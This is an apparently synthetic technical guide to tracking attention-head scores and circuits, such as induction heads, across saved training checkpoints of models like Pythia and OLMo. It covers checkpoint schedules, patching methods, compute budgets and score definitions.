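# Tracking attention-head scores and circuits across saved training checkpoints

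## Attention heads, circuits and saved checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Most developers who release a model publish only the final weights. A few also publish checkpoints, copies of the weights from earlier steps, which let researchers study how the inside of a single model changes during training.

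Tracking attention heads and circuits across checkpoints is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a network produce its behaviour. Most work in the field treats a model as a fixed object. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that public series of checkpoints have made it possible to study training systematically. Researchers can find which components do a job by studying a finished model, but with a series of checkpoints they can also find when a component first did that job, which component it was, and what did the job before.

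### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The small models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A token is often a whole word, but not always. A less common word such as "Ralph" may be one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. So "the previous token" can mean the previous word or an earlier part of the same word.

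The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and keeps one such vector for every position in the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each layer holds a set of attention heads and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Heads move information between positions. MLPs work on each position separately. Every one of these components takes in the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream:

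stream after layer *n* = token's initial vector + outputs of all heads and MLPs up to layer *n*

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at each position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can delete or swap a single head's contribution and then run the rest of the network. Transformers rescale the stream before each component processes it, which complicates the arithmetic slightly, but the additive description is close enough for most purposes.

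### The two halves of an attention head

At each position, an attention head determines how much to draw from each earlier position and what information to carry over from it. These two functions are separable.

The choice of position depends on the QK half (for "query" and "key"). The head computes a query from the vector at the current position *i* and a key from the vector at each position *j* up to and including *i*. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives a score for the pair, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three positions become weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. These weights are the attention pattern, and a head "attends to" a position when it places a large weight there.

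The OV half (for "output" and "value") fixes what the head writes. Two matrices, W_V and W_O, transform the vector at each attended position, and the head adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position:

output at *i* = sum over *j* of (attention from *i* to *j*) × W_O W_V (vector at *j*)

Once the attention weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the vectors. Elhage and colleagues use this to isolate the OV half by recording the attention patterns in one run and holding them fixed in a second.

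An attention pattern describes only the QK half of a head, so a score based on patterns doesn't measure what the head writes. Two heads with identical patterns can write quite different things, and a head can place a large weight on a position but carry almost nothing from it. For example, many heads attend mainly to the first token when they find no match elsewhere, and the value vector there tends to be small.

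### The induction circuit

The best-known case of heads working together is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token A is followed by B and later appears again ("A B ... A"), the circuit raises the probability of B as the next token.

An induction circuit uses two heads in different layers to continue the sequence A B … A with B. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At B, it attends to A, and its OV circuit writes A's identity into B's residual stream. In a later layer, an induction head computes its query from the current token, the second A, and its keys from the previous-token information written by the first head. The query matches the key at B, so the induction head attends there, and its OV circuit copies B, raising B's logit.

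The later head's key thus contains information about the preceding token, which must be in the stream before the key is computed, so a one-layer model cannot form such a key. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that their one-layer models never formed induction heads. They then changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models gained the improvement in prediction from context that they had lacked, and models with two or more layers gained it earlier in training. This is decent evidence that one-layer models had lacked the improvement because their keys could not include information about the preceding token.

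Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second kind of induction circuit in GPT-2, in which the earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position. The induction head then shifts its query by one place and attends to B. This works only if the residual stream carries positional information. The Pythia models, which most checkpoint studies use, encode position inside the attention computation instead, so the previous-token circuit is the one to look for there.

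Induction heads are defined by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues feed the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. The tokens are random so the model can't rely on ordinary word statistics. A head that passes the test may also do other things. One such head, in a 40-layer model, also attended from a sentence in one language to the matching words in another.

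Induction does not always help. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the same researchers found that models which had just formed induction heads became much better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A model can be described as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another's input. A circuit, such as the induction circuit, is a part of that graph that suffices for some behaviour. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, require it to be the smallest such part, and note that circuits often include less than 5% of a model's edges. In practice, nobody can guarantee that a circuit is the smallest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to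 use and interpret activation patching*, say that much of the literature tests only whether a circuit is sufficient.

To find or check a circuit, researchers need a task and a number that measures performance on it. A standard task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model receives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Mary's minus John's. A logit difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times (*e*³) as probable as "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure partly because it can detect components that push against the right answer.

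All the evidence comes from forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs an input through the network from tokens to logits. A backward pass starts from one number, such as the logit difference, and works back through the layers to calculate how much that number would change if each internal value changed slightly. The fast methods of scoring edges rely on the backward pass because a single pass covers every internal value.

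Ablation means removing a component's contribution during a forward pass and recording how the measure changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both methods remove everything the component was carrying, including anything unrelated to the task.

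Patching is more selective, replacing a component's output with its output on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's output with its saved Louvre value. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Both sentences are in English and ask for a location, so patching doesn't identify components that handle only those shared features. Path patching replaces only the signal between two particular components.

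The direction of the replacement affects what the experiment shows. Noising puts values from the changed input into a run on the original, and shows which components the behaviour needs. Denoising puts original values into a run on the changed input, and shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, but denoising picks out only the neuron, because "Peace" is still missing when the head alone is restored.

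The reverse happens when either of two heads can do the job alone. Noising one head has no effect because the other still does the job, while denoising finds both. A researcher who uses only noising or only denoising can therefore miss part of a circuit, and which part depends on how the circuit's components are connected.

### Measuring the overlap of two circuits

Tracking a circuit through training means comparing the edges or nodes found at one checkpoint with those found at another. The common measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of members two sets share divided by the number in their union. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, their union has 150 edges and their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. They would need to share about 67 edges to reach 0.5.

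Size also affects the score. A 100-edge circuit and a 200-edge circuit score only 0.5 even if the larger contains every edge of the smaller. This matters because Tigges and colleagues, who compared sets of nodes in this way, found that circuit size can fluctuate considerably during training.

### Pythia's saved checkpoints

Most of this research uses Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large public text collection, and once on a version of it with near-duplicates removed. Models trained on the same version saw the same data in the same order, so differences between sizes do not come from different text.

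| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

Each model has 154 checkpoints: the random starting state at step 0, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so the full run processes just under 300 billion tokens.

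The early checkpoints are only a few steps apart at first, but there are none between step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerge in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, so the period just before they appear is one of the more poorly covered parts of training.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran every Pythia model at 32-bit precision because of a known problem with the 16-bit arithmetic used in training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out Pythia 2.8B after finding a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the recorded order of its training data. Such a mismatch would make it harder to tie a change to particular training text, but it would matter much less for scoring heads.

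In a small enough model, a series of checkpoints can show clearly when attention heads take on their roles. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) scored every head of a two-layer model during training on a synthetic copying task. At step 120, all the scores were negligible. By step 200, the first layer had previous-token heads and the second had induction heads. The model's error dropped at the same time.

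Pythia-160m is messier. Tigges and colleagues tracked head 6 in layer 4, which began copying the correct name in the IOI task after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. An analysis of the finished model would give no reason to suspect that the head had ever copied the name. Tests of the model's answers would not have revealed the change either, because its performance on the task stayed roughly level.

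## Choosing checkpoints and budgeting the computation

The gap between saved checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change. To find out when a head formed, they therefore need a rough idea of when to expect the change before they choose a model. Public checkpoint series differ in how early they begin, how far apart their checkpoints are, and whether the developer trained the same model more than once.

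### The public series

| Series | Size | Earliest checkpoint after step 0 | Length of main training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | step 1 (2M tokens) | 143,000 steps, 300B tokens |
| OLMo 1B-0724 | 1B | step 1,000 (2B tokens) | 1,454,000 steps, 3,048B tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 7B, of which 1B active | step 5,000 (20B tokens) | 1,223,842 steps, 5,117B tokens |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7B | 1B tokens | 928,646 steps, about 4,000B tokens |
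| OLMo 2 1B, early-training rerun | 1B | step 1,000 (2B tokens) | stops at 37,000 steps, about 78B tokens |

Tokens are a better scale than steps for comparing these series, because one step of OLMoE or OLMo 2 7B covers about twice as many tokens as one step of Pythia.

Pythia's checkpoints begin earliest in training, and it has the most repeated runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, giving five sizes from 14M to 410M ten runs each, all with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). Each run has 154 checkpoints, for a total of 7,700. The seed also changes the order of the training data, so a difference between two runs may come from the starting weights or from the data order. Above 410M, the closest thing to a repeat is the second run that Biderman and colleagues trained at each size on the deduplicated Pile. Estimates of when a head appears in Pythia-2.8B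 usually come from a single run.

The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), train for at least ten times as long as Pythia. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. The earliest published checkpoint is at 2 million tokens for Pythia, 2 billion for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE, so researchers can't use the published checkpoints to track what OLMoE learned during its first 20 billion tokens.

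Ai2's *OLMo* code repository offers OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. The 7B model's first checkpoint comes after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). Ai2 later retrained the start of the 1B model to get more closely spaced checkpoints, and published them as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. This rerun starts from the official model's step 0 and has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens. It differs from the original run because large training jobs are not fully deterministic. Both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so a researcher can compare their head scores at those steps before assuming that a change seen in one run happens at the same step in the other.

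*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints from the newer OLMo 3. The first stage has checkpoints at step 0, step 1,000 and onward to step 1,413,814, and two shorter stages of 47,600 and 11,921 steps follow. Step numbers restart at each stage, so a plot of the whole run has to add the lengths of the earlier stages to the later step numbers.

DataDecide, a set of models trained on different mixtures of data, is useful at 1B, where Pythia has no ten-seed set. It has three seeds at that size, each trained for 69,369 steps and 100 billion tokens. DataDecide's smaller models need more care because some runs continued past their planned length. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found this in three of four extra-seed runs on the main data mixture, one of which reached step 351,260. To avoid mixing the effect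 of the seed with the effect of extra training, the study compared seeds at a step that every run had reached, 37,500 for the 150M models and 45,000 for the 300M models.

### How finely a series can date a change

Suppose that induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Only one Pythia checkpoint falls inside that window, step 2,000 at 4.19 billion tokens. Its neighbours are at 2.10 and 6.29 billion. If a head scores near zero at step 1,000 and high at step 2,000, it formed during the 2.1 billion tokens between them, but the saved checkpoints are too far apart to determine whether it took that whole interval or a small part of it. OLMo 2 7B also has one checkpoint in the window, at step 1,000 (a little over 4 billion tokens), and OLMoE has none.

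A researcher can easily leave out step 2,000, the only Pythia checkpoint saved between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The 27 checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* include steps 1,000 and 3,000 but skip step 2,000, and the Pythia schedule that Xu lists goes directly from step 512 to step 3,000. Both schedules are reasonable for surveying the whole run but poor for dating induction heads. With the second, every head that formed between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens would get the same date.

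The same limit makes dates imprecise. Xu places OLMoE's induction circuit at 20 billion tokens, but that is the first available checkpoint, so 20 billion is only an upper bound. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that mostly attend to the first token jumps from 7% to 70% between two adjacent checkpoints in Xu's sample, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. That gap is half the length of Pythia's entire training run, so the change is "sharp" only relative to OLMo 1B's run of 3,048 billion tokens. At this spacing, a change that took 1 billion tokens would look the same as one that took 100 billion.

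Later in training, Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints are close together relative to the training already done. Going from step 1,000 to step 2,000 doubles the amount of training, while going from step 10,000 to step 11,000 adds 10%, and the last interval adds 0.7%. If a head fades at 200 billion tokens, the checkpoints can therefore date the change to within about 1%.

### Logarithmic spacing

Much of what happens to attention heads happens early, so most studies that can't afford every checkpoint space them logarithmically, with each one a fixed multiple of the one before. To place *n* checkpoints between an early point *a* and a late point *b*, the multiple is

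*r* = (*b* / *a*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B between 1 billion and about 4,000 billion tokens. The formula gives a multiple of 2.5 between successive targets, and the study used the saved checkpoint nearest each one.

If *a* is step 1, ten checkpoints of Pythia spread up to step 143,000 have a multiple of 3.7, and five of them fall before step 200, when the model has seen about 400 million tokens. In a study of induction heads, half the checkpoints would then come from a period when probably none exist. Starting at step 512 reduces the multiple to 1.9. Rounded to saved checkpoints, the schedule becomes 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 6,000, 12,000, 22,000, 41,000, 76,000 and 143,000. Step 0 is also worth adding because it shows what score a head gets from random weights.

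The best schedule depends on the question. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them before step 10,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which nine models from several families acquire skills, using about 20 checkpoints from each, which it reports as roughly 20 billion tokens apart. At that spacing, induction heads would form entirely within the first gap.

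The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, advises students to take 8 to 15 logarithmically spaced checkpoints, for example at steps 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and so on. Pythia has no checkpoints at steps 100 and 300, and the nearest are at steps 128 and 256.

### Coarse-to-fine and binary search

A coarse schedule can also start a search. The researcher scores every head at ten or so checkpoints, finds the neighbouring pair between which a score rises or falls, and then scores the saved checkpoints between them. If a Pythia head changes between steps 10,000 and 38,000, this adds 27 checkpoints, for a total of 37 instead of 154. The method misses any head whose score rises and falls again between two neighbouring checkpoints in the coarse schedule.

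Binary search requires even fewer tests. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* to find when each of the 50 small Pythia runs first solved a task. They counted a task as solved when the model's most likely next token was correct. If the final checkpoint passed, they tested one in the middle, then kept searching the earlier half after a success and the later half after a failure until they found the first success. With 154 checkpoints, this takes about eight tests per run, so 50 runs need about 400 tests instead of 7,700.

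They then dated the event to the midpoint between the first success and the checkpoint before it. A first success at step 1,000 gives a date of step 756, and one at step 2,000 gives step 1,500. The event could have happened anywhere between the two checkpoints, so a difference of a few hundred steps between two runs at this stage of training is little evidence that their true dates differ.

The search works only if success never reverses. Baherwani and colleagues checked this assumption for their tasks, and it held. Tigges and colleagues also saw task performance mostly hold or improve once learning began, though Pythia-70m got worse at subject-verb agreement near the end of training.

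Binary search is a good way to date a behaviour, but its assumption is much less safe for individual heads, whose scores need a sweep across checkpoints. The name-copying head in Pythia-160m stopped copying names a tenth of the way through training. A binary search would miss that it had ever copied them if the search started at the final checkpoint, or if it started in the middle, at about 150 billion tokens, and moved later after finding no copying there.

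### Precision and duplicate files

Very early checkpoints can produce numerical errors unrelated to learning. Xu measures selectivity, a head's attention to a target position divided by its typical attention elsewhere. In early Pythia 1B checkpoints, some of the typical values were too small to represent in 16-bit precision, so the ratio was undefined. Xu switched to 32-bit precision for Pythia and kept 16-bit for the two OLMo models, whose first checkpoints come much later.

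The explanation is slightly puzzling, since attention spread evenly over Xu's 256-token sequences would give each position about 0.004, which a 16-bit number can easily represent. But the remedy is practical. At 32 bits, the weights of Pythia-2.8B need about 11 GB of memory instead of 5.7 GB, which still fits on one ordinary research GPU. Using 32 bits for the whole series is better than changing partway, because the change itself could put a small step in the curve. Gradients need the same care. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, kept them at 32 bits even where the rest of the calculation used lower precision.

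Public checkpoints can be mislabeled. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of the 40 checkpoints it had collected for BLOOM, a multilingual family of models, were byte-for-byte duplicates. The study dropped both members of each pair because there was no way to tell which step label was right. In a plot of head scores, such a pair would look like a period in which nothing changed.

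Comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files' contents, catches duplicate checkpoint files in seconds. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) hashed every Pythia weight file it used and checked that no two checkpoints of the same model had the same hash.

### What each method costs

Head scores take the least computation of any measurement. A forward pass computes the attention pattern of every head, so one set of passes scores all of them. Xu's test set has 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, or about half a million tokens per checkpoint. Storage can be a bigger problem than computing time. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads, and storing their full attention patterns for one 256-token sequence takes 268 MB at 32 bits. Two thousand sequences would take more than 500 GB, so the program should reduce each pattern to a few scores and discard it.

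Path patching takes more computation because it tests heads one at a time. In the version Tigges and colleagues describe, the researcher first runs the original and the changed input and saves the internal values. Each sending head then needs two passes, one to compute what the receiving components would get if only that head had changed and another to measure the effect on the output. That makes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 passes for Pythia-160m and 2 + 2 × 1,024 = 2,050 for Pythia-2.8B. The researcher can lower the total by skipping heads in layers after the receivers. Tracing a circuit backwards from the output means repeating the procedure for each new set of receivers.

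Edge attribution patching avoids this growth by estimating the effects of all edges from a fixed number of forward and backward passes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the graph that Zhang and Wang used, so patching each one separately would take at least that many passes. With edge attribution patching, they scored every edge on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. EAP-IG, which averages gradients at several points between the two inputs, took 4.9 seconds.

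The number of passes stays fixed as models grow, but each pass gets slower. Zhang and Wang timed attribution patching of individual components on one L40S, a data-centre GPU. It took 0.4 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 small, 0.8 for Pythia-410M and 3.1 for Pythia-2.8B.

One variant of integrated gradients loses this advantage because it needs a full set of passes for each head. It averages gradients separately for each head, moving only that head between its values on the two inputs. A model with 1,024 heads and ten points per head needs 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama-3.1-8B. Pythia-2.8B has the same number of heads, so it would need as many passes, though each would be quicker. A methods section that says "integrated gradients" could mean either version, so it is worth checking which one before applying the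 method to 154 checkpoints.

### A budget for Pythia-2.8B

The repository for EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* stores the same weights in two file formats, each 5.68 GB. The calculations below assume that every checkpoint is the same size and that the task is IOI with 70 prompts, the number Tigges and colleagues used.

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Download, one format | 154 × 5.68 GB | 875 GB |
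| Download, both formats | 154 × 11.4 GB | about 1,750 GB |
| Attribution patching | 154 × 70 × 3.1 seconds | 9.3 hours |
| The same with EAP-IG | 9.3 hours × 3.1 | 29 hours |
| Faithfulness tests | 154 × 12 to 24 minutes | 31 to 62 hours |

Requesting a single format halves the download. At 100 MB per second, 875 GB takes about two and a half hours. A program that deletes each checkpoint after use needs only a few gigabytes of disk space. Parameter counts don't reliably predict file sizes in other series. The repository for Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B* is 5.95 GB, which is larger than a single copy of Pythia-2.8B, probably because Ai2 stores the weights at 32 bits.

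The estimate of nine hours for attribution may well be too high because it relies on the per-prompt timing. For GPT-2 small, that timing is 0.4 seconds, which is 25 times the 0.016 seconds per example in the edge-scoring test. Running many prompts together would explain much of the difference. The multiplier of 3.1 for EAP-IG also comes from GPT-2 small, and would rise with more points between the two inputs.

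To get a circuit from the scores, the researcher still has to choose how many edges to keep and test whether they reproduce the model's behaviour. This step, in the last row of the table, is easy to forget. Zhang and Wang report 12 to 24 minutes for such a test at ten circuit sizes, on models much smaller than Pythia-2.8B. Their figure includes reloading the model each time, so a program that keeps the model in memory should be faster.

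Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept 80% of the model's performance, using a binary search over circuit sizes from one edge to 5% of all edges. For a graph the size of GPT-2 small's, the search takes about 11 tests per checkpoint.

Their own experiments took far more computation than the table suggests. They worked for two months on a pod of eight A40 GPUs and estimated that they needed a quarter of its capacity, or about four GPU-months (2,900 GPU-hours). That total covered several model sizes and four tasks with 540 prompts between them, along with component scores and path patching. They did not search for circuits in Pythia-6.9B and 12B because that would have taken too much computation. They path-patched every checkpoint of Pythia-160m after its circuit had formed, but only about a third of the checkpoints in the larger models.

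### An order of work

Given these compute requirements, it makes sense to measure behaviour first, at every checkpoint. This needs only forward passes on the task prompts, and it shows where the more compute-intensive methods are worth using. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found at early checkpoints, where the model performs the task badly, are generally not meaningful. The program can score every head while the same checkpoint is in memory, so it needs to download each file only once.

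It also helps to start on a small model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, developed its procedure on Pythia-14M with all 154 checkpoints, then moved to Pythia-410M with 20. At 14M, the work can run on a laptop, and finding mistakes in a scoring script takes little compute.

Causal tests come last, at checkpoints before and after each change. For the name-copying head in Pythia-160m, that means one checkpoint before and one after it starts copying, one before and one after it stops, and the final model. A round of path patching at these five checkpoints takes 1,450 passes, compared with about 44,700 at all 154.

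This plan can miss a change in the role of a head that matters to the task if none of the chosen scores measures what the head does. Its curve stays flat, so the change doesn't trigger a causal test. Running a few extra tests at checkpoints where nothing seems to be happening helps catch such changes and takes fairly little compute.

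## Scoring every head for previous-token attention, prefix matching and copying

After choosing checkpoints, researchers compute the same few scores for every head at each one. The previous-token score finds candidates for the earlier head of the induction circuit. The prefix-matching score tests where the later head attends, and the copying score tests what it writes. A duplicate-token score is worth computing in the same pass because it uses the attention entries right beside the prefix-matching ones, and published descriptions sometimes confuse the two.

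### The entries behind each score

Write A[*i*, *j*] for the weight that a head places on position *j* from position *i*. On a text of *T* tokens,

previous-token score = average of A[*i*, *i* − 1] over *i* = 2, …, *T*

Prefix matching needs text that repeats. The usual input is a block of *L* random tokens followed by the same block again, so the second copy fills positions *L* + 1 to 2*L*. The token at position *i* in the second copy first appeared at *i* − *L*, and the token that followed it there is at *i* − *L* + 1. An induction head should attend to the follower, and a duplicate-token head to the earlier occurrence itself:

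prefix-matching score = average of A[*i*, *i* − *L* + 1] over *i* = *L* + 1, …, 2*L*

duplicate-token score = average of A[*i*, *i* − *L*] over the same positions

All three scores lie between 0 and 1. As a program:

1. Draw *L* different tokens at random, leaving out special tokens and the most and least common ones. Write the block twice and put a start-of-text token in front.
2. Run the model and keep every head's attention pattern A.
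3. For each head, add up the entries in the rows of the second copy:

```
for i in range(L + 1, 2*L + 1):
    prefix    += A[i, i - L + 1]
    duplicate += A[i, i - L]
    previous  += A[i, i - 1]
```

4. Divide each sum by *L*, then average over many sequences.

Most programming languages count from zero, so the start token is at position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to *L*, and the formulas work without adjustment.

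Block lengths vary a lot. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) used 50 tokens and 40 sequences, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used 1,000 tokens. Both leave out the last position, whose target is the first token of the second copy, but with 50 tokens this hardly changes the average. Block length has a larger effect on the baseline. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014 with a 50-token block, and less with a longer one. Very short blocks can also give high scores to heads that only attend to nearby tokens. With *L* = 5, the target is four positions back, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and the previous four scores 0.2 without matching anything.

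A separator between the copies shifts every entry by one. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) puts a separator between two 500-token copies, so the earlier occurrence is *L* + 1 positions back and the token after it is *L* back. A[*i*, *i* − *L*] is therefore the prefix-matching entry there, but it is the duplicate-token entry when there is no separator. A start token before the first copy doesn't change these distances because it shifts both copies equally.

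### A worked example

In this example, the block A B C D (*L* = 4) appears twice in a row, with no start token. The invented pattern below shows one head's attention from the four positions of the second copy. Prefix-matching entries are in bold.

| From | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (C) | 4 (D) | 5 (A) | 6 (B) | 7 (C) | 8 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (A) | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | |
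| 6 (B) | 0.15 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| 7 (C) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.75** | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | |
| 8 (D) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The prefix-matching score is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.64. The duplicate-token entries are one place to the left of the bold ones and average (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.08. The previous-token score over these rows is 0.04, so this is an induction head. A program that reads one position too far back would give this head a prefix-matching score of 0.08 and miss it, and would give a high score to every duplicate-token head. In a study of training, that program's curve for the real induction head would stay flat while the head formed.

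The example also shows why the start token helps. In row 5, the duplicate-token entry is the first position in the text. Without a start token, an attention-sink head would put nearly all its weight there, and that row alone would give the head a duplicate-token score of about 1/*L*.

A similar error comes from reading a whole diagonal with a library function instead of looping over the rows. In the full 8 × 8 pattern, the diagonal three places below the main one starts at A[4, 1], where the last token of the first copy attends to the first position and nothing has repeated yet. A sink head has a weight of about 1 there, so its prefix-matching score is 0.2 in this example and 0.02 with a 50-token block. The 0.02 is still higher than the 0.014 from evenly spread attention, and the error would appear in more and more heads as sinks form.

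A programmer can catch most of these mistakes by feeding the scoring function an artificial attention pattern with a 1 in every prefix-matching entry and 0 elsewhere. The prefix-matching score should be exactly 1 and the other two exactly 0. Plotting a few real patterns also helps. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* plotted them after scoring its heads, and they confirmed the scores.

### Four published definitions

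Most later work, including *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), takes its scores from Olsson and colleagues. But the three papers describe prefix matching using three different entries.

| Source | Test text | Entry the description names | Entry most likely read |
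|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 random tokens, four times over; 10 sequences | token before the earlier occurrence, *i* − *L* − 1 | *i* − *L* + 1 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 to 223 random tokens, four times over; 100 sequences | token after it, *i* − *L* + 1 | *i* − *L* + 1 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | 128 tokens containing one A B … A; 10,000 sequences | the earlier occurrence itself | the token after it |
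| Tigges and colleagues | a segment repeated | diagonal at distance *L* − 1, so *i* − *L* + 1 | *i* − *L* + 1 |

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that attends to the follower, the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. However, their method section describes averaging attention to the tokens that "preceded" the same token in earlier repeats. Taken literally, this would give the induction head in the worked example a score of 0.08. "Preceded" is probably a slip, because in small models the score correlated well with a second measure that picks out heads attending to the follower. That measure uses the weights, and how strongly each earlier head attends to the previous token, to test whether a head's queries match keys carrying the identity of the preceding token. A head whose queries match such keys attends to the follower.

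Bansal and colleagues specify their version of the prefix-matching score in pseudocode, which finds each earlier occurrence of the current token and reads the attention to the position right after it.

Bansal and colleagues' pseudocode also scales the score differently from Olsson and colleagues' description. With four copies of the block, a token in the last copy has three earlier occurrences. The pseudocode adds up the attention to all the followers and divides by the number of query positions, 3*L*, so a head that attends only to followers scores 1. Olsson and colleagues describe an average over all the entries, of which there are *L* + 2*L* + 3*L* = 6*L*. Taken literally, that gives the same head 0.5. The two versions agree when the block is repeated only once, which is a good reason to use a single repeat.

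Hoogland and colleagues describe the score as attention from the second A back to the first A, which is duplicate-token attention. But their program probably measures attention to the B that follows the first A. Their test sequences place a B there and keep both tokens out of the rest of the text, and the B would have no purpose if the program measured attention to the first A. The score also rose for the same two second-layer heads that a separate, weight-based measure had linked to the previous-token heads. Anyone who reimplements the score from the description alone will therefore probably get the wrong heads.

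Tigges and colleagues define all three attention scores as diagonals, using the same entries as the formulas above: one position back for previous-token heads, *L* back for duplicate-token heads and *L* − 1 back for induction heads. They describe the induction diagonal as attention from the end of the first segment to the start of the repeated one, which can't be literally right because a head can't attend forwards.

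A correctly computed score can still miss a head that performs the function in an unusual way. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained models with a penalty on prefix-matching attention. Some still learned to repeat random text, and one example attention pattern shows a head attending to positions one away from the usual target. Storing the attention on two or three neighbouring diagonals would catch this and takes almost no extra computation.

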